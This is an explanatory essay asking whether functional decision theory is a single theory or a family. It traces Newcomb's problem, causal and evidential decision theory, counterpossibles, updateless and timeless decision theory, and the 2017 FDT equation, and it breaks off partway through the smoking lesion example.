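# Is functional decision theory one theory or a family of theories?

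## Newcomb's problem, expected utility and impossible suppositions

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that an agent should choose the output of its decision function that would have the best results. An agent's decision function is the mathematical rule that takes in its beliefs and goals and returns a choice. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed FDT in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), the two theories that dominate the philosophical literature.

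Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent compares the possible outputs of a function. But a function that gives one output for a certain input cannot give another, so the agent has to work out what would follow from something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares did not supply a general way of doing this, so it is unclear whether "FDT" names a definite theory, a family of theories or a rule with a part missing. Any answer draws on older work in decision theory, which begins with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

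### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already forecast the agent's choice. She put the million in box B if she expected one-boxing, left the box empty if she expected two-boxing, and then went away. The agent knows all of this.

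| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

According to EDT, one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen. News of one-boxing would make it 99% likely that the million is in the box, for an average of $990,000. News of two-boxing would mean a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, for an average of $11,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing.

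CDT is the view that one should choose the act that would cause the best results. The agent's choice cannot affect whether box B contains money. Let *p* be the agent's probability that box B is full. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of *p*, so CDT recommends taking both boxes.

The theories disagree even when the predictor is far from perfect. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that, with these payoffs, EDT favours one-boxing once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005. Nozick had guessed that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal thinks he was wrong, and notes that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus.

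One-boxers point out that they tend to leave rich. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the two-boxer replies that people in business class are richer on average than people in economy, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich. The book also retells an older argument for two-boxing, which imagines a friend who has seen inside box B and wants the agent to get as much money as possible. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether box B is empty or full. The argument concludes that the agent, who knows this in advance, should take both without waiting for the advice.

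### One formula, two readings of "if"

For all this disagreement, CDT and EDT use the same basic formula. Each recommends the act with the highest expected utility, which is an average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by how likely they are:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* if *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum is over the possible outcomes *o*. U(*o*) is the utility of *o*, a number that measures how much the agent values it, and P(*o* if *a*) is the probability of *o* if the agent did *a*.

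The "if" is necessary because the probability of an outcome can depend on the act. *Causal Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a student who doesn't study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. His mistake is to treat the probability of passing as fixed, when studying would raise it. Everyone in the debate agrees that the probabilities must vary with the act, but they disagree about how.

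English has two kinds of "if" that illustrate the difference. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online guide by Yudkowsky, uses a standard pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination. The first, "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did," is plainly true, since somebody shot him. The second, "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have," is a much bolder claim, and most people who accept the first sentence reject it. To judge the first, one adds the information that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy to everything one already believes. To judge the second, one imagines history unchanged up to Oswald's decision, changes the decision, and lets events play out.

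In EDT, the formula's "if" has the first meaning, so P(*o* if *a*) is the ordinary conditional probability P(*o* | *a*), the probability of *o* and *a* together divided by the probability of *a*. In CDT, "if" has the second meaning, which is about what would happen. Yudkowsky and Soares also keep the formula, and present FDT as another reading of "if".

### Causal graphs and the "do" operation

The second reading needs a method, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed one of the most widely used. It starts from a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly influences the second. As Sjölander (2026) explains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, each variable has its own equation, which gives its value from the variables that point to it and a random term for everything the diagram leaves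 out.

In a simple graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition has arrows to the agent's act and to the prediction. The prediction has an arrow to the contents of box B. The contents and the act both have arrows to the payoff.

To evaluate one-boxing, Pearl's method performs the operation do(act = one-box). This replaces the equation that normally determines the act with the fixed value "one-box", then recomputes the variables downstream of the act and leaves all others unchanged. In this graph only the payoff is downstream of the act, so the prediction and the contents of box B stay the same.

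Intervening on an act differs from learning that it happened. Suppose the agent initially thinks it equally likely to take one box or two, and so gives box B a 50% chance of being full. If it learned that it had one-boxed, it would infer a one-boxing disposition, then a matching prediction, and raise the chance that box B is full to 99%. Under do(act = one-box), the chance stays at 50%, because the operation cuts the link between disposition and act, so the agent can't infer one from the other. One-boxing then has an expected value of $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000.

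Cutting the link seems plainly right in another standard case, the smoking lesion problem. In this hypothetical, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Smokers are therefore more likely to have cancer, though giving up would not help them. EDT in its usual form recommends abstaining. CDT recommends smoking, since do(smoke) does not change whether the person has the lesion.

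CDT's verdict depends on what the causal graph contains. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate each participant's thoughts, and that a participant could not then tell whether she was the original or the simulation. If she might be the simulation, her choice might determine whether the box is filled, and CDT recommends one-boxing after all.

It also depends on where one intervenes. Sjölander adds a node for the decision theory that an agent follows, draws an arrow from it to the prediction, and intervenes there, as a government might by teaching everybody CDT or everybody EDT. With the payoffs above, the CDT population is richer only if the switch from EDT to CDT raises the probability of a two-boxing prediction by less than 0.001. A causal decision theorist can accept this result and still take both boxes, because the result concerns which theory to teach, not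 which act to perform once the boxes are in place.

### Suppositions that could not be true

People do change their decision theories, so Sjölander's intervention describes a possible situation. FDT requires the stranger supposition that the agent's decision function gave a different output for the same input.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too, although neither machine affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares think of a good predictor and the agent in the same way, as two systems computing the same function.

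Most people would say that if 6288 + 1048 were 7337, both calculators would display 7337. This claim is a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" part is logically impossible.

The standard account of "would" sentences, from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, is not useful for impossible suppositions because it makes every such sentence true. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. "If A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in all the closest possible worlds where A holds, meaning those most like the actual one. When A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so there are none where B fails and the sentence is true. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles* compares this to the sentence "all the zebras in my office are wearing pants", which is true if the office has no zebras. On this account, it is true that both calculators would display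 7337, and also that both would display 12.

If every conditional with an impossible antecedent is true, an agent can't use such conditionals to calculate expected utility. Suppose its function in fact outputs one-boxing, so two-boxing is an impossible output. Then "if the function output two-boxing, the payoff would be $1,001,000" is true, and so is the same sentence with $1,000 or $0. Every outcome gets a probability of 1, so the weights add up to more than 1 and the expected utility of two-boxing is no longer an average. Ordinary conditional probability doesn't solve the problem, because an impossible output has probability zero and conditioning on it would require dividing by zero.

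Some philosophers, the vacuists, accept that all counterpossibles are true and attribute the impression that some are false to habits of speech and thought. Timothy Williamson, a leading vacuist, argues that the judgements behind this impression fail on reflection. The paper *Williamson on counterpossibles* discusses his example of a man who answered "11" to "what is 5 + 7?" but believes he answered "13". The intuitive judgement is that if 5 + 7 were 13, the man would have got the sum wrong, and that it is false that he would have got it right. This judgement might fail because subtracting 12 from both sides of 5 + 7 = 13 gives 0 = 1, so if the man gave 0 right answers, he also gave 1.

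Nonvacuists hold that some conditionals with impossible antecedents are false. *Impossible Worlds* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two sentences about Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, a task later shown to be impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, mathematicians would have been amazed" seems true, while "If Hobbes had squared the circle, mathematicians would not have been amazed" seems false. To preserve that difference, nonvacuists usually keep the standard account and add impossible worlds to it, so that there is a closest world where Hobbes succeeds.

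This only helps if something settles which impossible worlds are close. In a world where 6288 + 1048 is 7337, 6288 + 1049 might be 7338, because adding one more still makes the total one larger, or it might still be 7337, its actual value. Logic gives no guidance, since both worlds break its rules. Kocurek reports several attempts at a systematic measure of closeness, with varying success. Some cases are easier than others. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Hartry Field, who thought that nothing sensible could be said about a world without the number 17, but a good deal about one where the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, was false. An agent that relies on counterpossibles to choose between boxes has to know which of them are true and which are false.

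### What the name of a decision theory can pick out

The name of a decision theory may refer to one exact formula that takes an agent's probabilities and utilities and returns a verdict. If two people start from the same numbers and get different verdicts, one of them has made a mistake. EDT comes close to this. Its defenders do disagree about cases, but only because they disagree about which probabilities to use. For example, the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that EDT recommends two-boxing, because an agent who knows its own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the prediction from its act.

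A name may also stand for a formula that is missing an input. CDT in Pearl's style requires a causal graph as well as probabilities and utilities, a feature that Yudkowsky and Soares cite as a precedent for FDT. The calculation can't be done without a graph, but it is mechanical once the graph is supplied. Two people can therefore apply the rule correctly and still reach opposite verdicts because they drew different arrows in their graphs.

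A name may also cover a whole class of formulas that share a principle, as "CDT" does in its general use. Stalnaker, and after him Allan Gibbard and William Harper, weighted each outcome by the probability that it would result if the agent did the act. Lewis listed the complete hypotheses about how the things an agent cares about depend on its acts, evaluated the act under each one, and took an average, weighting the results by the hypotheses' probabilities. James Joyce used imaging, which takes the probability of each world where the agent does not do the act and moves it to the nearest worlds where the agent does. A fourth version uses Pearl's "do" operator.

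These formulas are not always equivalent. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, compares several of them, identifies the assumptions under which they coincide, and gives a case where an assumption fails. Someone offers to sell, for $100, a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. The buyer will lose either $99 or $100. But suppose there is no fact about how the coin would have landed. Then "if I bought the ticket, I would lose $99" is false, and so is the same sentence with $100. Both get probability zero, so Gibbard and Harper's formula gives the purchase an expected utility of zero, no worse than declining. Lewis's version uses the chances of heads and tails instead, and gives an expected loss of $99.50.

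Philosophers still speak of causal decision theory (CDT) as one theory. Lewis wrote in *Causal decision theory* (1988, first published in 1981) that causal decision theorists "share one common idea" and differ mainly in emphasis and formulation. He had good grounds for this, since all the versions agree about Newcomb's problem as usually understood and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, make equivalent recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold. But the shared idea is less precise than its long history might suggest. Sjölander defines CDT as maximising the average result across a population, distinguishes this from maximising the agent's own result, and finds no clear statement in earlier work of which one people meant. If smoking benefits 60% of a population and harms the other 40% by as much, everyone should smoke under the first rule, but only the 60% should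 under the second, provided agents know which group they are in.

The range of views a theory's name covers affects what it takes to refute the theory. The $100 ticket is a serious problem for Gibbard and Harper's formula, but a causal decision theorist can give up that formula and keep CDT. That response would not work against a proof that two-boxing is irrational, because the proof would count against every version of CDT.

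## From timeless and updateless theories to "logical decision theory", 2009 to 2016

The idea behind FDT, that an agent chooses the output of a computation, is older than the name. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum Yudkowsky had just started, were already discussing it in 2009. Two theories came out of this discussion. Wei Dai proposed what became updateless decision theory (UDT), and Yudkowsky had been developing timeless decision theory (TDT) but had not published it. People on the forum referred to TDT so freely that one reader asked what exactly they meant by it.

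### Updateless decision theory

Dai, a computer engineer, doubted that Yudkowsky would publish soon, so he combined ideas from the forum with some of his own in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009). *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009 and notes that Dai did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory". Dai imagines a decision algorithm S with access to its own source code. S receives an input X, containing all its memories and sense data, and must return an output Y. Dai asks what would happen if S returned Y on input X instead of some other output Z.

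The simplest consequences concern other programs. If a program runs S on X, it will receive Y at that step, and one can follow the difference through the rest of the program. If a program never runs S but contains different code that always gives the same output as S, what it does also depends logically on what S returns.

Dai then treats the physical universe as a program that contains S. The agent may not know which program the universe is, so it has a list of candidates and a utility function over their execution histories, which are complete records of what happens as the programs run. For each output it could give, the agent works out how likely the various histories would be and averages their utilities. It returns the output with the highest average. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this average as

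EU(*Y*) = Σ M(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × U(*E*)

Here *E* is a combination of histories, one for each candidate program. M(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability that the programs would produce the histories in *E* if the algorithm returned *Y* on input *X*. This is the expected utility formula that CDT and EDT share, except that M gives "if" a different meaning than either theory does.

The theory is "updateless" because the agent does not revise its probabilities after an observation. Dai illustrates this with counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov had introduced earlier in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

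An agent that updates on the coin landing heads sees only a loss of $100. Dai's agent, which starts with $100, still averages over both outcomes of the coin flip. If the predictor is never wrong, paying leaves the agent with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way, so it pays. It would also pay a much less reliable predictor, as long as paying raises the probability of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

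An updateless agent can still learn. In another of Dai's examples, the agent draws balls from an urn of five red and five white balls, and before each draw it states the probability that the ball will be red. A scoring rule rewards accuracy. The agent does best by saying 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. Ordinary updating would give the same probabilities, but the agent finds them by working out which output would score best on each input.

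### Choosing whole policies

Dai's first version, now called UDT 1, selects an output only for the input the agent has actually received. He revised it in a post of 19 February 2010. *UDT1.01*, a 2024 essay on making the theory computable, quotes his explanation. He had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would produce the best overall strategy, but then found an apparent counterexample in which copies of an agent receive different inputs and have to coordinate.

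The revised theory, UDT 1.1, selects a policy, a complete rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. In McAllister's notation, the agent finds the policy *f* with the highest value of

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

and does so before looking at its input. It then looks up what that policy prescribes for the input X.

Both versions depend on M, which Dai did not define. He assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies beliefs about the consequences of its outputs. He listed two problems as open, uncertainty about mathematics and how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. He also called the use of expected utility a temporary placeholder. McAllister observes that the formalism doesn't specify how much of the candidate programs' source code M can read.

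How much UDT 1 and UDT 1.1 differ in practice can depend on M. If M happened to favour one way of coordinating, UDT 1 could find the right outputs without Dai's revision. UDT 1.1 guarantees that the agent compares whole policies, but it doesn't explain where the probabilities come from any more than UDT 1 does.

The revision also makes the calculation enormous. Suppose an agent has two available actions and receives one of two observations at each of ten steps. In *UDT1.01*'s model, the agent must choose an action for each of 1,023 possible observation histories, which gives 2 to the power of 1,023 policies, a number with 308 digits. The agent also needs to know in advance how its surroundings would respond to each policy. The essay objects that the problem description includes all this information from the start without explaining where it comes from.

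### Timeless decision theory

Six days after Dai's post, Yudkowsky summarized his own theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). Its central instruction is that an agent should choose as though it controls the output of the computation it implements, everywhere that computation runs. His longer account, *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), adds two things to Pearl's causal graphs.

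The first addition represents uncertainty about mathematics. Suppose two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to compute 678 × 987. Someone has inspected every transistor in both machines but hasn't done the multiplication, and knows only that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. In an ordinary causal graph, nothing connects the two displays once the initial states of both machines are known. Each display would have an independent 50% chance of showing either number, so the graph would assign a 25% chance to 669,186 appearing in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune.

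Nobody who trusts the calculators would believe that. Yudkowsky points out that such a person would not pay ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if the displays disagree in this way. He therefore adds a node for the result of the multiplication, with arrows to both displays. The arrows reflect how a person's uncertainty behaves, since seeing one display reveals the answer and therefore what the other will show. He does not think that numbers physically affect the machines.

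The second addition is a similar node for the agent's own decision. In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent is Andy, a human mind running on a computer. The predictor copies Andy at 7 a.m., runs the copy to see which boxes it takes, and fills or empties box B accordingly. The original Andy chooses at 8 a.m. In the graph, a logical node stands for the output of Andy's decision computation. Arrows run from this node to the copy's choice and the original's, and from the copy's choice to the contents of box B.

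CDT performs the "do" operation on what Andy does at 8 a.m., which leaves the copy's choice and the contents of the box unchanged. TDT performs it on the logical node. Setting that node to "one-box" makes the copy take one box, so box B is full and Andy gets $1,000,000. Setting it to "two-box" leaves box B empty, and Andy gets $1,000. TDT therefore recommends one-boxing. Yudkowsky's 2009 formula tells the agent to pick the action *a* with the highest value of

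Σ P(this computation yields *a* □→ *o* | rest of the universe) × U(*o*)

where □→ means "if this were so, that would be so", and the agent evaluates it with the "do" operation on the graph.

Unlike the standard account of "would" sentences, this method gives usable answers about impossible suppositions. In the graph, Andy's output is a variable that can take two values, and the equations below it give one payoff for each value. But the method doesn't determine which arrows to draw from the logical node.

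Yudkowsky accepts that all but one of the worlds a TDT agent considers are logically impossible. He argues that the agent can still reason about them because it doesn't yet know which ones are impossible, just as mathematicians could reason sensibly about Fermat's last theorem being false before anyone proved the theorem. He thinks CDT is worse off, because a CDT agent imagines Andy and his copy choosing differently even though it already knows that they run the same computation. In Arbital's introduction for philosophers, he concedes that a causal decision theorist can reply that she is imagining a change in a physical variable, not thinking about algorithms at all.

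TDT agrees with CDT in cases that resemble the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky's example is a gene that makes people both fond of chewing gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among non-carriers the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing therefore lowers the risk for everyone, even though it is evidence that one carries the gene.

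Yudkowsky had to explain why carriers and non-carriers behave differently before he could draw the graph, because if everyone followed TDT, everyone would chew. He supposes that the gene determines which of two decision computations a person runs. The gene doesn't affect the output of either computation, because a fixed computation gives the same result whoever runs it. If the carriers' computation had a different output, more or fewer carriers would die, but the same people would carry the gene. TDT therefore recommends chewing.

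Yudkowsky presents this graph as only one possible mechanism, and the theory has no general procedure for drawing such graphs. In 2009 he wrote that TDT would solve 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature if one set up the graph correctly. He admitted that he did not yet have a general way to draw graphs for computations that depend on other computations, or that reason about them without simulating them exactly.

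The 2010 paper leaves the same kind of gap. A predictor that is right only 99.9% of the time is not running Andy's exact computation, so the two do not share a logical node. Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction, calls his reasons for this "somewhat ad-hoc", and says he will discard the solution if someone shows it fails. He postpones the formal statement of the decision algorithm and describes its core in words. He writes that "ask a human mathematician" will do for now as an answer to what probabilities an agent should assign to the possible results of a computation.

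That stopgap has the same function as Dai's "mathematical intuition". Both theories treat a choice as the output of a computation that may run in several places, and both need probabilities for mathematical facts that the agent hasn't worked out. Yudkowsky is more specific than Dai about what to do with those probabilities. In UDT, M could come from a "do" operation on a graph, ordinary conditional probability or something else.

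The two theories also treat observations differently. A TDT agent updates on what it has seen before choosing an act, so it would keep its $100 in counterfactual mugging. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2009 that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of TDT's open problems by leaving out this update.

By 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, were treating the two main ideas separately. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) discusses policy selection, which comes from UDT 1.1, and logical counterfactuals, which are conditionals about a computation having a different output. It presents both as leads for future research.

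### The label "logical decision theory"

Yudkowsky later grouped these theories under the name logical decision theory (LDT) in a set of introductions on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. The main page, *Logical decision theories*, defines LDTs as algorithms that follow some variant of the rule of deciding as though one determines the logical output of one's decision algorithm. It calls FDT a "variant" of LDT.

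The other introductions are just as vague about how many theories the label covers. Arbital's introduction for philosophers calls LDTs "really a family", with no member clearly better than the others in all respects. Yudkowsky, in *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, promises "several families" of them. A guide page on Arbital adds that the theories have "varying levels of formalization". "LDT" therefore names a class of theories that share a principle, much as "CDT" does.

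The first versions of the introductions are undated, but Yudkowsky probably wrote them in about 2016. They mention contracts running on Ethereum, a computing network that launched in July 2015. He kept revising them. The main page's statement that a formal paper on FDT "is now available" dates from 2017 or later. The introduction for computer scientists was last updated on 18 August 2019, and the one for philosophers is still marked as a draft with missing links and diagrams. Any particular sentence about FDT in them may therefore be newer than the 2017 paper.

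### The Arbital formula for FDT

Arbital's introduction for philosophers gives FDT a formula of its own:

Q(*s*) = [ argmax over π in Π of Σ U(*o*) × P(⌜Q = π⌝ ▷ *o*) ] (*s*)

Its parts have the following meanings:

- **Q** is the agent's decision algorithm, meaning the whole calculation that it is now running.
- ***s*** is the agent's sense data.
- **π** is a policy, and **Π** is the set of all the policies that the agent could adopt.
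- **⌜Q = π⌝** is the proposition that, as a matter of logic, the output of Q is the policy π.
- **P(⌜Q = π⌝ ▷ *o*)** is the probability of the outcome *o*, conditional on that logical fact.
- **U(*o*)** is the utility of the outcome, as before.

"Argmax" selects the policy with the highest sum. The final (*s*) applies that policy to the agent's sense data, which gives an action. Q appears on both sides, so the agent has to reason about the formula it is computing. Yudkowsky assumes that Q has access to its own formula, which a standard technique from mathematical logic makes possible. One open problem he lists is how to describe a more realistic agent that doesn't fully know its own algorithm.

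This formula is closer to UDT 1.1 than to TDT. McAllister's formula has almost the same form, with *f* in place of π, execution histories in place of outcomes, and M in place of the operator ▷.

| Theory | What the agent compares | Where the probabilities come from |
|---|---|---|
| UDT 1 | Outputs for the input it has received | A "mathematical intuition" |
| UDT 1.1 | Policies | A "mathematical intuition" |
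| TDT | Outputs of its current computation | A "do" operation on a graph with logical nodes |
| FDT on Arbital | Policies | The operator ▷ |

Yudkowsky acknowledges that the operator ▷ has no general definition and says that work on an exact algorithm for it is still in progress. He adds that many discussions of CDT take for granted what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and he considers FDT no less formal than CDT in that form. If it seems obvious how the world would have looked had one's algorithm given a different output, FDT gives a clear verdict relative to that intuition.

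The comparison is fair to philosophers who treat causal counterfactuals as given, but it also means that FDT's verdicts can change with the intuition. In Newcomb's problem, the formula recommends one-boxing, as EDT does, if ▷ makes the prediction vary with Q's output, and two-boxing, as CDT does, if ▷ leaves the prediction fixed.

Yudkowsky would reject the second way of using ▷, and he offers some principles that rule it out. One is consistency. Anyone who imagines that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13) should imagine it being prime everywhere, and likewise all copies of Q should change their output together. Another is that the agent should correctly value the option it actually takes. For example, if a predictor has filled box B in two-thirds of past cases, a CDT agent that hasn't yet decided could value two-boxing at about $668,000, then take both boxes and find only $1,000.

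These principles still leave a lot of freedom. Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that, since all but one of the imagined worlds are impossible anyway, we can imagine them in whatever way helps the agent end up rich and keeps its choices coherent. He also reports that logical decision theorists disagree over whether an agent should ever consider a world it already knows is impossible. If ▷ is partly a matter of design, there may be more than one good way to define it.

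### Two partial definitions of the operator

The introduction for philosophers describes two special ways of computing ▷, each producing a usable theory for some problems. TDT adds logical nodes to a causal graph and applies the "do" operation to them. Yudkowsky thinks this method handles all the standard dilemmas as well as CDT ever did. In proof-based decision theory, the agent adds "Q outputs π" as a premise and works out what it can prove from it.

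He says neither is complete. Nobody has a general algorithm for building causal graphs that include logical facts, and it is unclear whether TDT's graphs can represent anything more complicated than the same algorithm running in two places. He was less cautious in his 2010 paper, where he also drew arrows to predictors that run a different computation from the agent's. The proof-based method has "weird edge cases", which indicate that it captures the intended meaning of ▷ only some of the time.

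On this account, FDT is a member of the LDT family and also a formula that can be completed in several ways. TDT is another member of the family, and its graphs provide one way to complete the formula. The result would still differ from the TDT of 2010, because it selects policies without updating and so could pay the $100 in counterfactual mugging. An argument against TDT's graphs would count only against that completion, not against the formula itself. For the same reason, FDT itself implies a verdict only if every acceptable definition of ▷ leads to it, and Yudkowsky's principles do not determine which definitions are acceptable.

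## The 2017 equation and how it reaches a verdict

The 2017 paper has a more definite statement of FDT than the Arbital formula. In place of the undefined operator ▷, Yudkowsky and Soares use Pearl's "do" operation on a graph that the agent receives as an input. The result is an equation that anybody with the right inputs can apply, and it is the best reason to think that "FDT" names a single theory. It is number (4) in the paper:

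FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* in A of E(V | do(F = *a*))

A is the set of actions open to the agent, V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is the expected value of V. For each action in A, the agent supposes that F has that action as its value and calculates the expected utility. It then performs the action with the highest expected utility.

The equation has three inputs. *P* is the agent's probability distribution, which covers both physical facts, such as whether box B is full, and the results of calculations. For example, it includes a variable for 6288 + 1048 and should put nearly all of that variable's probability on 7336. *G* is the dependency graph, which shows what else changes if the result of a calculation changes. The last input, *x*, is everything the agent has observed.

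F is short for FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) with each input underlined, which stands for the output of the agent's own decision function given *P*, *G* and *x*. Almost the same expression therefore appears on both sides of the equation. On the left, it means the action the agent chooses. On the right, the underlined version names a variable in the agent's model, and the agent can try different values for it.

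This is the same kind of self-reference as in the Arbital formula, and a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 permits it. Informally, a program can have access to its own code (Keller, 2010, *The Recursion Theorem*). The University of Waterloo course notes *Recursion Theorem* give a two-line Python program as an example. The first line stores a piece of text with a gap in it, and the second prints that text with a copy of itself in the gap. The output is the program's own source code.

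An FDT agent's model can refer to itself by similar means. The agent doesn't need to know the value of F beforehand, just as one can write down "6288 + 1048" before doing the sum. But Kleene's theorem shows only that the model can have a node for the agent's output, not which other nodes depend on it.

### Subjunctive dependence and the dependency graph

The paper introduces subjunctive dependence for this purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. Their main example is the two calculators on opposite sides of the globe.

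The paper argues that the calculators don't need a shared history to agree. If humans and aliens discovered arithmetic independently and built calculators on different sides of the universe, their calculators would still give the same answers.

Causal dependence is a special case of this relation. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, she would have written a different number if it had displayed one. Coincidences don't count. If the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

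FDT uses subjunctive dependence the way CDT uses causation. An FDT agent supposes that its function had a different output, changes everything that subjunctively depends on that output, and leaves everything else alone. The graph *G* shows which things to change. *G* is an input because the 2017 paper has no general method for working it out.

They also considered avoiding impossible suppositions by having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision function, which is at least possible. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem has studied the function the agent really uses. To keep her predictions accurate, the agent would have to imagine her predicting as if that function behaved like the substitute, which brings back the original difficulty.

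### How the equation differs from CDT's

The paper's equation (3), for CDT, has a similar form:

CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* in A of E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)

Here *G* is an ordinary causal graph. A CDT agent intervenes on Act, its physical action, while an FDT agent intervenes on F, the output that determines the action. Levinstein and Soares (2020) use the same rule in *Cheating Death in Damascus* and sum it up as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

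The equations also differ in how they use observations. In the CDT equation, the term "Obs = *x*" means that the agent updates its probabilities on what it has seen. Equation (4) has no such term, and *x* appears only inside F, so a new observation changes which node the agent intervenes on. An agent that sees rain, for example, chooses its function's output for rain.

As with Dai's updateless agent, this usually leads to the same choice as updating would. The two methods can lead to different choices when the output for rain also affects what happens in other cases or how likely the agent is to see rain.

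Like UDT 1, equation (4) chooses an act for the observation the agent has received, though a footnote in the paper states a preference for a version that chooses whole policies.

CDT, EDT and FDT agree whenever an act is correlated with the rest of the world only through its effects. They can disagree when the act is also correlated with something it doesn't cause, such as a prediction that someone has already made.

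### Newcomb's problem

In FDT's graph of Newcomb's problem, F has arrows to the agent's act and to the prediction. The prediction has an arrow to the contents of box B, and the payoff depends on those contents and the act. *P* gives the prediction a 99% chance of matching F.

Setting F to "one-box" makes the agent take one box and gives box B a 99% chance of being full. The expected value is

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

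Setting F to "two-box" makes the agent take both boxes and gives box B only a 1% chance of being full. The expected value is

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

FDT therefore recommends one-boxing. EDT gives the same two averages. (The paper has $999,000 for the EDT agent's one-boxing, a misprint for $990,000.) But an EDT agent gets them by conditioning on its act, so if it were certain that it would take both boxes, it could not condition on taking only one, because that would have probability zero. An FDT agent can be certain of its choice and still compare the options, since the "do" operation replaces whatever value it expected F to have.

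Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a problem this raises. An FDT agent that can follow the reasoning above will be almost sure it will one-box, and so about 99% sure that box B is full. If it held that 99% fixed, taking both boxes would be worth $991,000 and taking only box B would be worth $990,000. It seems the agent should change its mind and take both.

The 2017 paper's answer is that the agent has no reason to hold the 99% fixed. In the agent's graph, it can two-box only if F has a different value, and the prediction would then probably be different too. The agent believes that the box is full, and also that the box would probably be empty if its function output two-boxing. Given the graph, this answer is correct. A causal decision theorist who rejects it must reject the arrow from F to the prediction or deny that F is the right place to intervene.

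### The smoking lesion

In the paper's version of the smoking lesion problem, people with the lesion have a 99% chance of fatal lung cancer and everyone else has a 1% chance. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

With these numbers, the problem has the same structure as Newcomb's. The same probabilities and payoffs fit both stories if the two-boxing disposition is renamed "lesion", the empty box "death" and two-boxing "smoking". Yudkowsky and Soares credit this observation to Gibbard and Harper. EDT and CDT agents can both reuse their models with the new labels. The EDT agent abstains for the same reason that it one-boxes, and the CDT agent smokes for the same reason that it two-boxes.

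An FDT agent needs a new graph. "Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" draws no arrow in it from the agent's output to cancer, because a lesion doesn't model the agent's reasoning as a predictor does.

To complete the graph, they suppose that the lesion determines which of two decision functions the agent runs, much as Yudkowsky did with the chewing-gum gene. The two functions have different utilities, so an agent with the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and an agent without it values smoking at −$1. The functions' outputs are labeled F-lesion and F-healthy, and the agent can't tell by introspection which one determines its act.

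Let *p* be the probability that the agent has the lesion, and *q* the probability that F-healthy is "smoke". For an agent that does have the lesion, the values are:

- Setting F-lesion to "smoke": *p* × $11,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)
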